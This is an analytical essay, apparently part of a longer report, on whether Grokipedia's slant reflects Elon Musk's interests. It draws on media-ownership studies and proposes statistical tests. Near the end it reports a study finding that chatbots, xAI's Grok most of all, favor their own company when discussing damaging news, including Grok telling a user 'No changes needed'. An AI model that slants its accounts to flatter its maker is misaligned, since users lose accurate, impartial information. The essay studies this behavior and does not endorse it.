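Ruwiki and Grokipedia both concentrate their changes on a few subjects. Ruwiki's editors were about 44 times as likely to change a page linked to both Ukraine and Russia as an average page. Grokipedia's articles on controversial topics were about twice as likely as its articles overall to lack the notice crediting Wikipedia. This ratio is much smaller than Ruwiki's, but it could not have exceeded 2.3 because about 44% of all Grokipedia articles lacked the notice. Grok rewrote too much of Wikipedia for this comparison to show how selective it was.

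Both sites also changed their sources. Ruwiki's changes mostly favored one side, citing Russian officials in place of Ukrainian ones. The sources Grokipedia added at launch, from Breitbart to Iranian state media, did not clearly favor one side.

Substituted terms are much clearer evidence of steering on Ruwiki than on Grokipedia. On Ruwiki, "invasion" becomes "military operation" and Navalny becomes a "blogger" instead of a politician. When editors make the same replacement on hundreds of pages, it is unlikely to be chance. Grok rewords nearly everything in the articles it rewrites, so a single changed word is weak evidence of steering. A researcher could still list politically loaded pairs of terms and check whether Grokipedia consistently prefers one side's terms.

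Deletion is common on Ruwiki and the Chinese sites. The Economist's *The Kremlin is rewriting Wikipedia* found that Ruwiki mentions the Ukrainian city of Kherson without referring to the war. Grokipedia also omits things, as its Trump article shows. But its rewritten articles are usually longer than Wikipedia's, and much of the slant that reporters noticed was in added arguments against a subject's critics. A method that finds deletions could pass the Ruwiki test and still miss slanted additions. A closer control would be a set of articles that a language model wrote under known instructions to favor one side.

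## What happens to coverage when a news outlet changes owner

A method that detects Ruwiki's slant still cannot show who caused the slant in a disputed encyclopedia. Researchers who study news have the same problem, so they often compare newspapers or television stations before and after a sale. The sale puts a new owner in charge, while the audience and most of the staff stay the same at first.

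### Readers' tastes and owners' wishes

Suppose a conservative businessman owns a conservative newspaper in a conservative town. He may have ordered the slant, the editors may be printing what local people will buy, as they would under any owner, or he may have bought the paper because he already liked its politics. The newspaper's articles from a single year would fit all three explanations.

Gentzkow and Shapiro tried to separate the influence of owners from that of readers using 429 daily newspapers from 2005, many of which belonged to groups with newspapers in several states. If owners impose their politics, newspapers in the same group should resemble each other more than their readers' politics would predict.

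Gentzkow and Shapiro found a correlation of 0.29 between a newspaper's slant and the average slant of its owner's other papers. But groups tend to own papers in similar places. After accounting for the local Republican vote and the paper's state, they found a correlation of only 0.09, which could be due to chance. They also measured owners' politics by the political donations of newspaper companies and their executives, and found no clear relationship with slant.

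Readers' politics explained about 22% of the differences in measured slant among newspapers in the same state, and the owner's identity explained about 4%. A newspaper can also change its readers' opinions, which would produce a similar pattern. To check for this, Gentzkow and Shapiro predicted each area's politics from church attendance between 1972 and 1998, which a newspaper's slant is unlikely to have affected. The relationship between readers' politics and slant was about the same when they used these predictions.

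The 4% figure is uncertain, with a margin of error from zero to about 13%. The slant index is also noisy. If noise makes up 63% of the measured differences within states, as Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated it does overall, then an owner share of 13% of the measured differences would be about a third of the real ones.

They also had to leave out the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal*, *USA Today* and the *Christian Science Monitor*, because these have no local market. An owner who wants political influence would probably prefer one of these four to a small-town daily, and Grokipedia is also more like them than like a small-town daily.

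### Difference-in-differences and the sale of the Wall Street Journal

A sale can serve as a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that allows a before-and-after comparison with unaffected cases. The comparison is necessary because news changes for many reasons. If a newspaper prints more about politics after a sale, there may have been an election. Difference-in-differences therefore subtracts the change at an outlet that kept its owner from the change at the outlet that was sold:

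D = (S₁ − S₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

S is the sold outlet and C the comparison outlet, with 0 for before the sale and 1 for after it.

In *Changing Owners, Changing Content*, Archer and Clinton (2017) used this method to study Rupert Murdoch's purchase of the *Wall Street Journal* in August 2007. Six people coded every front-page story and editorial in the *Journal* and the *New York Times* on weekdays in 2007 and 2008, and in three months of 2004. The table gives the average share of front-page stories that were about politics.

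| Newspaper | January 2007 to the sale | After the sale | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 29.9% | 47.1% | 17.3 |
| *New York Times* | 59.8% | 66.6% | 6.8 |

D is 17.3 − 6.8, or about 10.5 percentage points. If the *Journal* had changed only as much as the *Times*, about 37% of its front-page stories would have been political instead of 47%.

This calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two newspapers would have changed by the same amount without the sale. They can start at different levels, as these two did. Nobody can test the assumption directly, because the *Journal* of 2008 without Murdoch can't be observed. Researchers usually check whether the outlets changed by similar amounts before the sale. If they did, the assumption is more plausible but still unproven.

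The 2004 figures raise some doubt about whether the sale caused the change in the *Journal*'s coverage. In the months that Archer and Clinton coded from that election year, 38.5% of the *Journal*'s front-page stories were political, compared with 60% of the *Times*'s. That gap of about 21 points is much closer to the 19 points after the sale than to the 30 points just before it. Election years may narrow the gap between the two newspapers whoever owns the *Journal*.

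Archer and Clinton have a good reply, since an effect of about 11 points remained after they removed all stories about candidates and campaigns. But the 2008 financial crisis is another possible cause. They counted a story as political if it mentioned public policy or a federal agency, and a financial newspaper covering bank rescues would have had to mention both. Their claim that the results "unambiguously demonstrate" that ownership matters seems too strong, although comparisons with *USA Today* and the *Washington Post* gave even larger effects of 18 and 19 points.

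The study measured how much politics the *Journal* printed, not which side the coverage favored. The share of editorials about politics hardly changed relative to the *Times*, but it was already about 80% at both newspapers. Archer and Clinton could not tell whether Murdoch wanted more political news for its own sake or expected it to sell. The *Journal*'s circulation was almost unchanged between 2007 and 2008, while the *Times*'s fell by 3.6%, so he may have judged the market well.

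### Local television stations bought by Sinclair

Sinclair Broadcast Group, a large owner of American local television stations, is a better test of political slant because it has a conservative reputation. It requires its stations to air certain centrally produced segments, some of which featured a former Trump White House official.

Martin and McCrain (2019) studied Sinclair's purchase of 14 stations from Bonten Media Group, completed on 1 September 2017. Ten of these stations had their own news programs. They cut transcripts from June to December 2017 into segments of two and a half minutes and used software to sort the segments by topic. They compared the purchased stations with others in the same local markets, which had followed similar trends before the sale.

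After the purchase, the share of airtime given to national politics rose by about three percentage points relative to the other stations, an increase of roughly a quarter. The share given to local politics, which averaged about 12.6% across the whole sample, fell by about 1.5 points. National political coverage also moved to the right on a version of Gentzkow and Shapiro's phrase index. The shift was small compared with the differences in Congress, but it was about one standard deviation among local stations.

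The stations probably didn't make these changes to please their audience. A typical program had about 25,000 viewing households, and the purchased stations lost about 600 per program relative to their competitors. The loss could be due to chance, but the data rule out a gain of more than about 700 households.

Some of the changes may have had more to do with cost than politics, since Sinclair can produce a national story once and show it on all its stations. The stations it bought increased their coverage of scandals involving Trump about as much as coverage of foreign policy, which an owner interested only in helping Trump probably wouldn't have wanted. But cost alone doesn't explain why the language moved to the right, because distributing neutral stories would save just as much.

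*Does Local News Stay Local?* (2025) found a similar shift from mostly local subjects to politicized national ones on the YouTube channels of stations that Sinclair bought. These channels show what the stations chose to promote online, so they are not a complete record of their broadcasts.

In *Media Consolidation*, Martin, Mastrorocco and Ornaghi (2026) compared Sinclair with Nexstar and Gray, the two other largest station owners, to see whether any large company would have made the same changes. The three companies bought stations at different times, so the researchers could compare stations before and after each purchase with others that had not changed owners. They used news transcripts from 2013 to 2019 to estimate the effects separately for each company.

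Stations bought by Sinclair cut their mentions of local places by about 10% after the purchase, while stations bought by Nexstar increased theirs by a similar amount. Mentions of local politicians fell by 30 to 40% of the usual level at Sinclair's stations and rose by about as much at Nexstar's. Purchases by Gray had no clear effect on either kind of mention. The differences remained when the researchers compared only stations in the same market, so the kinds of places where each company bought stations probably don't explain them.

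Martin and colleagues suspect that politics explains part of the difference. Sinclair has a controlling family with conservative views, and its executives donate mostly to Republicans. Nexstar has no controlling family, and its political action committee splits its donations evenly between the parties. Both companies increased advertising, so both seem to care about profit. The study did not measure slant, but it is good evidence that the effect of a sale depends on the buyer.

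### Takeovers of national television in Italy and France

Control of an outlet can also change without a sale. In Italy, the governing coalition largely controls public television. Silvio Berlusconi, who already owned the main private network, led the center-right to victory in 2001. Durante and Knight (2012), in *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses*, found that news on public television then moved to the right. Some left-leaning viewers switched to a public channel that the left still controlled, while right-leaning viewers became more likely to watch public channels they had avoided.

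The switching only partly offset the rightward shift in what viewers saw. Many of the people an owner wants to persuade keep watching out of habit or because they like the other programs, even though slanting the news too far should in theory drive them away.

In a more recent case, the businessman Vincent Bolloré gained control of several French channels in 2015 when he took over the Canal+ Group, which includes the news channel now called CNews. *Hosting Media Bias* (Cagé, Hengel and colleagues, 2022) compares his channels with others using difference-in-differences. The radical right's share of guest airtime on CNews was 7.4% in 2013–14 and had risen by nearly 15 percentage points by 2019–20.

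The University of Mannheim's *After Takeover, French TV Channels Broadcast 50% More Far-Right Opinions* summarizes the research on the takeover. The 50% increase in its title becomes a doubling, relative to other channels, when the researchers include activists and commentators. French regulators monitor politicians' speaking time but not that of these other guests, so an owner can shift a channel's politics while appearing to follow the rules. A study that used only the regulators' figures would miss much of the shift.

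Cagé, Hengel and colleagues (2025), in the French study *Political Bias in the Media*, found that decisions by the outlet accounted for three quarters of the differences in political coverage, while journalists' own preferences mattered little. Many journalists left after the takeover, and hosts were more likely to leave the channels that had been further to the left. The journalists who stayed largely adapted to the new direction, and salary data showed that their cooperation cost the new owner almost nothing.

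### Coverage of an owner's own business

All of these studies measure broad changes in coverage, but an owner who does not care about his newspaper's average slant may still care a great deal about a law that affects his income. *Corporate ownership and news bias* (Gilens and Hertzman, 2000) tested whether such interests affect coverage by comparing newspaper reports on the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which loosened the limits on how many television stations a company could own. Gentzkow and Shapiro report that newspapers whose owners stood to gain from the change covered the Act more favorably than those whose owners did not.

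This design does not require a newspaper to change owners. It also rules out differences in events as an explanation for the result, because all the newspapers were covering the same law in the same months. Readers' tastes are an unlikely explanation too, since few people choose a newspaper for its views on television licensing. But the companies may have differed in other ways. For example, reporters at a company with television stations might hear the industry's arguments more often and find them convincing, without any pressure from the owner.

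Snider and Page, in *Does Media Ownership Affect Media Stands?*, studied another part of the same Act, which gave television broadcasters free use of airwaves worth between $11 billion and $70 billion. They also found that owners' economic interests affected news coverage. But they warn against generalizing, because the owners had an extraordinary amount of money at stake. Such owners may not interfere in ordinary stories.

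### Why the studies reach different results

Gentzkow and Shapiro found that owners have little effect on a newspaper's overall slant, which conflicts with the later studies less than it seems to. They note that owners can still matter on particular subjects, and cite the Telecommunications Act as an example. They add that their findings may not apply in countries with less press freedom or more state ownership, such as Berlusconi's Italy.

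Results also depend on which owners are studied. Most owners in a study of hundreds of ordinary newspapers are companies that want to make money, whereas researchers chose Sinclair, Murdoch and Bolloré partly because people already suspected them of steering coverage. An average across many owners can hide the few who steer. *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (2026) examined 39 changes of newspaper ownership and found no evidence that the purchased paper moved toward the slant of the buyer's other outlets. But if three of the 39 buyers had moved their paper all the way to that slant and the others had changed nothing, the average paper would have moved only about 8% of the way, which would be easy to miss.

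That study also had no direct measure of what each buyer wanted, so it used the average slant of the buyer's other outlets. This works if the owner imposes one political line everywhere, but works badly if the other outlets are slanted to please their own readers, because the average then reflects those readers' tastes.

Other recent studies do find that outlets become more alike when they share an owner, but they measure content rather than political slant. *Measuring Organizational Influence on Digital News* (2026) compares completed purchases with deals that fell through. The failed deals serve as a control because a buyer may pick outlets that are already becoming more like its own, whether or not the purchase goes through. Coverage converged after completed purchases but not after failed ones.

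*Who Owns the Online Media?* (2026) looks at pairs of news sites that gained or lost a common owner. The typical change of ownership had little effect on how similar their coverage was. In one set of estimates, the seven biggest changes, each involving more than 100 pairs of sites, had an average effect almost five times as large as that of the other 85. Large groups can save money by running the same articles on many sites, which would make the sites more similar without moving them left or right. A new owner could therefore change much of an outlet's content without changing its slant.

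A newspaper also risks losing more of its audience than a television station does when its slant changes. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that a newspaper would lose about 18% of its variable profit (revenue minus the costs that vary with circulation) if it moved one standard deviation away from the most profitable slant. That would discourage most owners, though the estimate is very uncertain. Martin and colleagues found no drop in television viewing after Sinclair's purchases and could rule out a drop of more than about 3%, so a television owner has more freedom to follow their own preferences.

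### What researchers can use to study Grokipedia

Musk has controlled Grokipedia since it opened, so there is no earlier version under another owner to compare it with. The closest substitute is the Wikipedia article that Grok adapted or replaced. But Grokipedia differs from Wikipedia in its writer, rules and choice of sources as well as its owner, so comparing the two articles does not isolate Musk's influence.

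Reader demand could still explain a lean to the right. People who are happy with Wikipedia have little reason to switch, so a new competitor has a commercial reason to appeal to those who think it is too liberal. A founder with no political opinions might make the same choice. The owner would still be steering the encyclopedia, but this would not show that he wanted to spread his own views.

Demand probably limits Musk less than it limits the owner of a local newspaper, because Grokipedia is free to read and he can afford to run it at a loss. Redirecting a language model should also be easier than redirecting a newsroom, since it requires less cooperation. Bolloré had to replace journalists or wait for them to adapt, whereas xAI can change the instructions for every future article at once.

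The method that transfers best is Gilens and Hertzman's, because it depends on differences in the owner's interests instead of a change of owner. Grokipedia has only one owner, so a researcher would compare subjects in which he has a stake with similar subjects in which he has none. Wikipedia's articles can show how favorable an account of each subject is when someone else writes it:

D = (G₁ − W₁) − (G₀ − W₀)

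G and W are the average favorability of Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's articles, with subscript 1 for the owner's subjects and 0 for the others. In an invented example, Grokipedia's articles on the owner's companies score 0.7 and Wikipedia's score 0.4, a gap of 0.3. Their articles on similar companies he doesn't own score 0.5 and 0.4, a gap of 0.1. D is therefore 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Subtracting the 0.1 removes any general tendency of Grok to write more favorably about companies than Wikipedia does.

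Instead of parallel trends, this calculation assumes that Grok would have departed from Wikipedia equally on both sets of subjects if the owner had no stake in either. That assumption could easily fail, because Musk's companies have unusually enthusiastic admirers and Grok may simply have imitated their tone. The comparison companies should therefore also have many online admirers, and the researcher should check whether Grokipedia flatters them too. A researcher who has saved copies of the articles from before and after a dated change to Grok's instructions could also compare the two versions.

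## Whether Grokipedia's tilt follows Elon Musk's own interests

Researchers have to look at how Grokipedia treats matters that concern Musk and few other people, because a general tilt to the right would not be evidence of his influence in particular.

A finding is evidence of steering only to the extent that it is more likely with steering than without it. In a hypothetical example, if a steered encyclopedia has a 90% chance of leaning right on immigration and an unsteered one with conservative sources has a 75% chance, finding that lean multiplies the odds of steering by only 1.2 (0.9/0.75). If the chance of a hostile article about one of the owner's former colleagues is 60% with steering and 10% without it, finding one multiplies the odds by six.

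### What Musk's influence would predict

The table compares what a researcher should expect if Musk's interests shape the articles with what to expect if the articles are merely conservative.

| Subject | Musk's interests | Ordinary conservative slant |
|---|---|---|
| His biography | More praise and fewer controversies than for other conservative billionaires | About the same as for them |
| His companies | Better treatment of Tesla than of other carmakers | No special treatment of Tesla |
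| His rivals and critics | Hostility to people he has quarreled with, whatever their politics | Hostility to the left, whether or not he has quarreled with them |
| Politicians he funds | More favor than other Republicans receive | The same favor as other Republicans |
| Questions on which he departs from his party | Agreement with Musk | Agreement with most Republicans |

Issues on which Musk disagrees with other Republicans should be especially useful. He has defended visas for skilled foreign workers, which many of Donald Trump's supporters want to restrict, and he attacked Trump's 2025 tax and spending law for adding to the national debt. The Forward calls pronatalism an obsession of his, though others on the right also support it. No study seems to have checked whose position Grokipedia's articles favor on visas or the 2025 law, though this would be one of the easiest tests to run.

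These tests could also miss real steering. If Musk only wanted the encyclopedia to support ordinary conservative positions, nothing in it would point to him in particular.

### The biographies of 1,614 American politicians

In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of Democrats and Republicans from Andrew Jackson to the current Congress. They collected 1,162 pairs in February 2026. On 8 November, five days after the midterm elections, they collected those pairs again and added 452 more. Most of the politicians are historical, and 959 of the 1,614 held no office by November.

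They used Political DEBATE, a classifier for political text, on every sentence of at least five words. It estimates the probability that "the author of this text supports conservatives", and does the same for liberals. Koch and Posztos averaged these probabilities over each biography and defined two measures:

lean = average probability for conservatives − average probability for liberals

lean shift = Grokipedia's lean − Wikipedia's lean

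A positive lean shift means that Grokipedia's biography reads as if a more conservative author wrote it. In a typical case, the biography of Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, has a lean of 0.056 on Wikipedia and 0.182 on Grokipedia, a shift of 0.126. A shift of that size would occur if the probability for about one sentence in eight rose from near 0 to near 1.

One sentence about DeWine did change that much. Wikipedia reports that he signed a law banning abortion after a fetal heartbeat is detected. Grokipedia reports the same thing but begins with "A longstanding pro-life advocate", and the classifier's probability that the author supports conservatives rises from 0.000005 to 0.9999996. That seems far too confident, since the description is accurate and an opponent of DeWine could have written it. Koch and Posztos acknowledge that the classifier cannot distinguish taking a side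 from describing a politician's positions.

The table shows the results for February.

| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Number of biographies | 572 | 590 |
| Share that shifted right | 89% | 53% |
| Average change in probability for conservatives | +0.129 | +0.044 |
| Average change in probability for liberals | +0.002 | +0.043 |
| Average lean shift | 0.126 | 0.001 |

The average for Democrats is close to zero because Grok added about as much conservative-sounding text as liberal-sounding text to their biographies, but it added only conservative-sounding text to those of Republicans.

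Koch and Posztos also measured 98,013 biographies of all kinds of people and found an average shift of only 0.002, so Grok's style doesn't sound conservative by itself, at least outside politics. A simpler count of phrases typical of Republicans in Congress gave a similar result. Grokipedia used these phrases more than Wikipedia did in biographies of Republicans, but not in biographies of Democrats. The pattern also persisted through Grokipedia's mass rewrite in March. In November the average shift was 0.125 for the same Republicans and 0.000 for the same Democrats.

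### Whether Grokipedia favors a party

Koch and Posztos compared lean with ideology to find out why the parties differed. For the 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, they used DW-NOMINATE scores, which run from about −1 for the most liberal voting records to 1 for the most conservative. For each additional point, lean rose by 0.437 on Grokipedia, about twice the 0.210 on Wikipedia. The ratio was similar among current members of Congress, within each party, and among the pairs of articles closest in length.

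Subtracting Wikipedia's line from Grokipedia's gives the expected shift for a politician with score *x*:

shift = 0.067 + 0.227x

For a liberal at −0.5, the shift is 0.067 − 0.114 = −0.047, a small move to the left. For a conservative at +0.5, the shift is 0.067 + 0.114 = 0.181, a move to the right almost four times as large.

Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum "rather than favoring a party". The slope supports the claim about stretching. They suggest that the model may write about each politician as that politician's supporters would, which would move liberals left and conservatives right without any instruction from Musk.

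But stretching alone would have moved the two politicians by the same distance. The offset of 0.067 also shifts a politician exactly in the middle to the right, along with any Democrat with a score between about −0.3 and zero. If a supportive voice counts as favorable treatment, conservatives get more of it than equally strong liberals. Vlahos and colleagues likewise found a tilt toward economically right-wing parties. The claim that Grokipedia favors no party therefore seems too strong.

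The offset has possible explanations other than favoritism. The zero on the DW-NOMINATE scale is based on votes in Congress, not on a standard of fair writing. If Wikipedia's biographies all lean slightly left, the offset could be a correction. The classifier might also be better at detecting conservative language than liberal language. Even if the offset does reflect favoritism, it would favor conservatives in general, which wouldn't show that Grokipedia follows Musk's own interests.

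### Republicans in races where Musk's committee spent money

Koch and Posztos tested for Musk's influence more directly. His political action committee, America PAC, reported spending more than $270 million on the 2024 and 2026 elections. Koch and Posztos compared 27 Republicans in races where the PAC had spent at least $100,000 with 31 Republicans in races where it had spent nothing but other outside groups had spent at least $1 million.

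The average shift to the right was 0.172 for the 27 and 0.156 for the 31. The difference is 0.016, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.039 to 0.072, so it could easily be due to chance.

The test rules out a large effect but not a moderate one. The top of the interval, 0.072, is half the average shift that other Republicans receive. On the fitted line, a politician would have to be about 0.32 points more conservative to receive that much additional shift, which is a big difference within one party. The width of the interval implies a standard error of about 0.028, so if Musk's candidates received an extra 0.03, about a fifth of the usual Republican shift, the test would detect it less than one time in five.

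Koch and Posztos also found that Grok had not edited the 27 articles at a higher rate than the others during the campaign. It edited six of the 27 (22%) and eight of the others (26%). These counts are small, and Grok made no edits at all for much of the spring and summer of 2026.

Campaign spending is also a narrow measure of what Musk cares about. Political committees spend on races they think they can influence, so the candidates they back are not necessarily the ones their founder likes best. If Musk wanted Republicans to control Congress, he would have reason to help the 31 as well as the 27, and comparing the two groups would not detect help given equally to both. Steering could also make articles about his candidates' Democratic opponents harsher, which the test did not examine. Musk also probably cares more about his own biography than about any of these 58.

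### Musk's entry and his companies

Reporters looked up Musk's own entry as soon as the site opened. Time's *How Elon Musk’s Wikipedia-Alternative ‘Grokipedia’ Describes Elon Musk* (2025) found that it followed his career much as Wikipedia's did, but described him at points in "rapturous terms" and played down or omitted several controversies. The Verge's *Grokipedia Is Racist, Transphobic, and Loves Elon Musk* (2025) reported that the entry left out his father's emerald interests and his grandfather's pro-Nazi views. The entry was long enough to include them. It had nearly 11,000 words and over 300 references, according to Wired's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Pushes Far-Right Talking Points* (2025).

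NBC News' *Elon Musk launches Grokipedia as an alternative to 'woke' Wikipedia* (2025) reported the most telling omission. Musk's entry did not mention a gesture he made at a rally in January 2025, which many historians and politicians viewed as a Nazi salute. Musk had publicly attacked Wikipedia that month for its description of the gesture, so anyone could have predicted, nine months before Grokipedia opened, that he would want it removed. The same isn't true of the emeralds. But NBC News also found that Trump's entry did not mention the jet he accepted from Qatar or the cryptocurrency he promoted, so Grok may leave out the controversies of prominent conservatives in general.

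The Verge found that Musk's companies and their products also fared better on Grokipedia, and that their articles were much longer than Wikipedia's. The article on Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, was about four times as long. That is not unusual for Grokipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that a typical article without the Wikipedia notice had an outline 4.6 times as long as its Wikipedia counterpart's.

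The tone of these articles is better evidence. Futurism, a technology news site, found that the article on Tesla's Cybertruck used promotional language and criticized press coverage of the truck. Other reviewers thought the article on Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, reflected his views. The New York Sun's *Grokipedia Is Misunderstood* defends the site but admits that even a fan of Musk would question how the Tesla page handles the company's critics. It also finds it odd that Musk's biography credits his loss of about 20 pounds to intermittent fasting.

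### His opponents and his posts

Grokipedia's launch articles criticized some of Musk's opponents. The one on Wired called the magazine emblematic of the media's "systemic leftward lean", and the one on Wikipedia alleged an "ideological skew" to the left, according to Michigan Public (2025). Musk has said similar things, but so have many other conservatives, so these articles are consistent with both columns of the table of predictions.

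The article on Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, raises the same problem. Triedman and Mantzarlis quote its statement that his time as chief prosecutor drew criticism for low prosecution rates in child sexual exploitation cases, and they note that Musk has made this accusation. But Musk is not the only one to make it, since Starmer's opponents in Britain had attacked his record as a prosecutor for years. The article also criticized his office's handling of complaints against the television presenter Jimmy Savile, which Boris Johnson had raised in Parliament in 2022.

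OpenAI is a more useful case, because Musk co-founded the company, left it and later sued it, while American conservatives have no settled view of it. Business Insider's *Grokipedia vs. Wikipedia* (2025) compared the two encyclopedias' pages on five contentious subjects and found wide differences on Gamergate, a harassment campaign in video gaming, but more similarity on OpenAI. If Musk's quarrels had shaped Grokipedia's articles, the OpenAI page would have been an obvious target, so the similarity is evidence against steering, though weak evidence because it comes from a single page.

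Triedman and Mantzarlis also counted citations of Musk's account on X and found 186 in Grokipedia and 49 in Wikipedia. The extra 137 are about 0.3% of the roughly 40,000 additional citations of X in Grokipedia. For comparison, a single article, on Sarah Anne Williams, cited its subject's own account 99 times. Where the citations of Musk appear would matter more than how many there are. A citation that supports a claim about immigration would suggest that Grok treats him as an authority, while one in an article about a SpaceX launch is unremarkable.

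### Why these examples are weak evidence

Reporters chose these pages and looked for controversies they already knew about. Suppose an article on a famous man could mention 30 controversies, and a fair writer has a 10% chance of leaving out each one. The chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. An omission from Musk's entry is therefore weak evidence of tilt until someone counts how many controversies comparable entries leave out.

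Grokipedia also flatters people who have no connection to Musk. In Prospect's *Elon Musk versus Wikipedia continues an age-old battle over truth* (2025), a critic of the site reports that his own entry was extremely flattering. Adair thought the articles read as if Grok had been trained on too many online résumés. Musk's entry could therefore be full of praise even if he never asked for it.

Users' suggestions could have affected later versions too. Hadad and colleagues examined 13,116 changes users suggested in the first month, and the entries on Musk and his companies were among those attracting the largest shares of contributors. Suggestions can't explain the launch text, because Grok had not yet begun to carry them out.

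Most of these observations also date from the first few days. According to Монахова's *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска* (2026), Grok had already rechecked Musk's page when a Russian business site reported that updates had resumed, so the entry may have changed. The missing SpaceX flotation, also mentioned in Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April* (2026), suggests that nobody was closely managing the articles on Musk's businesses by June 2026. Someone could still have shaped them when Grok first wrote them.

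### A test with other billionaires and companies

Comparing Musk and his companies with similar subjects would be a fairer test, as long as researchers chose the subjects before reading any of the articles. They could compare Musk with 19 other well-known billionaires, including conservatives such as Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen. They could compare Tesla with Rivian and BYD, SpaceX with Blue Origin, and Neuralink with Synchron.

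For each person, the researchers would list controversies from court rulings, regulators' penalties and a fixed set of newspapers. They would then calculate

O = share that Wikipedia mentions − share that Grokipedia mentions

If Wikipedia mentions 18 of Musk's 20 controversies and Grokipedia mentions 12, O is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. If O averages 0.1 for the other billionaires, Musk gets 0.2 more protection from Grokipedia than they do. Praise could be compared in the same way, using scores from raters who do not know which encyclopedia they are reading.

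The researchers would rank all 20 people by O to judge whether the extra 0.2 could be due to chance. If Grok treats Musk like the others, he has a 1 in 20 chance of coming first, which meets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With only four comparison billionaires, he would have a 1 in 5 chance of coming first, so even a clear result would be weak evidence.

Comparing Grokipedia's coverage of Musk with its coverage of his rivals would provide a further check. A model biased toward technology founders in general should describe Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about as favorably as Musk. If Grokipedia played down Musk's controversies but dwelt on Altman's, a general bias toward founders could not explain the difference.

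### How Grok discusses bad news about xAI

No one appears to have run this test on Grokipedia, but in *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) ran a similar one on chatbots. They selected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and had three models from each company discuss them. Their 25 prompts included requests to summarize a story, judge whether its author was fair, and advise whether to boycott the company. Other language models then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on its language, content and completeness. Finke and Casper registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting the answers.

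They fitted this equation:

Y = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + γₖ + νₜ + θχ + ε

Y is how favorable an answer is to the company in the story, and μ is the overall average. The next four terms adjust for how positive model *i*'s answers usually are, how damaging story *j* is, how high judge *k* usually scores and which prompt, *t*, the model received. χ is ½ if the story is about the model's own company and −½ if it is not, so θ is how much more favorable a model's answers are to its own company than to the others. A θ of 1 would mean a model's answers were as favorable as possible to its own company and as unfavorable as possible to the others.

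| Company | θ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

xAI's models favored their own company the most, by roughly 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale. In one example, Grok 4.3 received a blog post about an earlier Grok model that had consulted Musk's posts before answering questions on Israel and Gaza. When the prompt asked how the user should change their dealings with xAI, Grok answered "No changes needed" and praised the company for fixing the problem so quickly.

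The judges showed no measurable preference for their own companies, so biased judging probably doesn't explain the result. The size of xAI's lead is less certain because, in the wider pool of stories that Finke and Casper screened, those about xAI were the most damaging on average. That may have given xAI's models more room to soften the news. The equation adjusts for how favorably models in general discuss each story, but not for that extra room.

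The study is the best available reason to expect favoritism toward Musk's companies on Grokipedia, since models from the same family write the articles. The evidence is still indirect, because writing an encyclopedia article is a different task from advising a user about a news story, and xAI may give Grok different instructions for it. Only one of the 25 prompts asked about the company's chief executive, so the study is also weak evidence of how Grok treats Musk himself.

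Finke and Casper cannot tell whether the companies intended this favoritism. A company could deliberately train its model to protect the company's reputation, or it could cause the favoritism by accident, for instance by training the model on its employees' writing. The favoritism could also arise without such training, because the model has information about who made it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) supports that last possibility. When researchers gave models a different identity, the models favored the company associated with that identity. The effect extended to the companies' chief executives, although it also depended on how well known each executive was.

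Models do not always favor the company that made them. In *Value Leakage* (2026), researchers showed models a social-media post about whether language models would lead to human-level AI, and varied the company tagged in it. Two OpenAI models gave the same probability whether the post tagged OpenAI or another company, and Google's Gemini gave a lower one when the post tagged Google.

xAI could help settle the matter by having Grok write the Tesla and SpaceX articles twice, once under its own name and once under the name of another company's model. If the praise disappeared under the other name, Grok's identity would explain it, and nobody at xAI need have asked for it.

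## Evidence from instructions, public statements and edit records

Even a clear pattern of favoritism toward Musk's companies would not show that he asked for it. His own statements, the instructions xAI gives Grok, and the articles' edit records could provide more direct evidence.

### What Musk said Grokipedia was for

In June 2025, before the project had a name, Musk wrote on X that xAI would use its next model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and would then train Grok on the result. When he discussed the idea with Sacks at the September conference, he explained how it might work for a Wikipedia page. Grok would decide which claims were true, partly true or false, look for missing context, and write a corrected version.

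Musk announced Grokipedia at the end of September, calling it "a necessary step towards the xAI goal of understanding the Universe". Engadget's *X's Grokipedia is online after it briefly crashed out* reports that he then delayed the launch "to do more work to purge out the propaganda". Fortune (2025) notes that Musk, who owned most of xAI at the time, promoted the site as less biased than Wikipedia, which he often calls "Wokipedia". On 31 October, after readers noticed how many pages Grok had copied, he said the copying was intentional. His team had told Grok to compile Wikipedia's top million articles and change their content.

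The statement about the top million articles is the most useful of these because it describes an instruction as well as an aim. It shows that the company was involved in producing the differences from Wikipedia. But Musk did not say what kinds of changes Grok should make, and the changes included both the readable summary of Ellen David's career and the omission of Musk's gesture from his own entry. An owner can also order a rewrite without choosing the resulting slant, for example if his team asks only for corrections and the model then relies on poor sources.

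The delay suggests that someone at xAI read a draft, disliked its politics and had it changed. Musk has called Wikipedia an extension of media propaganda, so by "propaganda" he probably meant text that was too close to the mainstream press. But he gave no examples, and the launch version still cited Chinese and Iranian state media thousands of times. The same model probably wrote the withheld draft and the launch version within a few weeks, so most of the differences between them would show what he considered propaganda. xAI does not appear to have released the draft.

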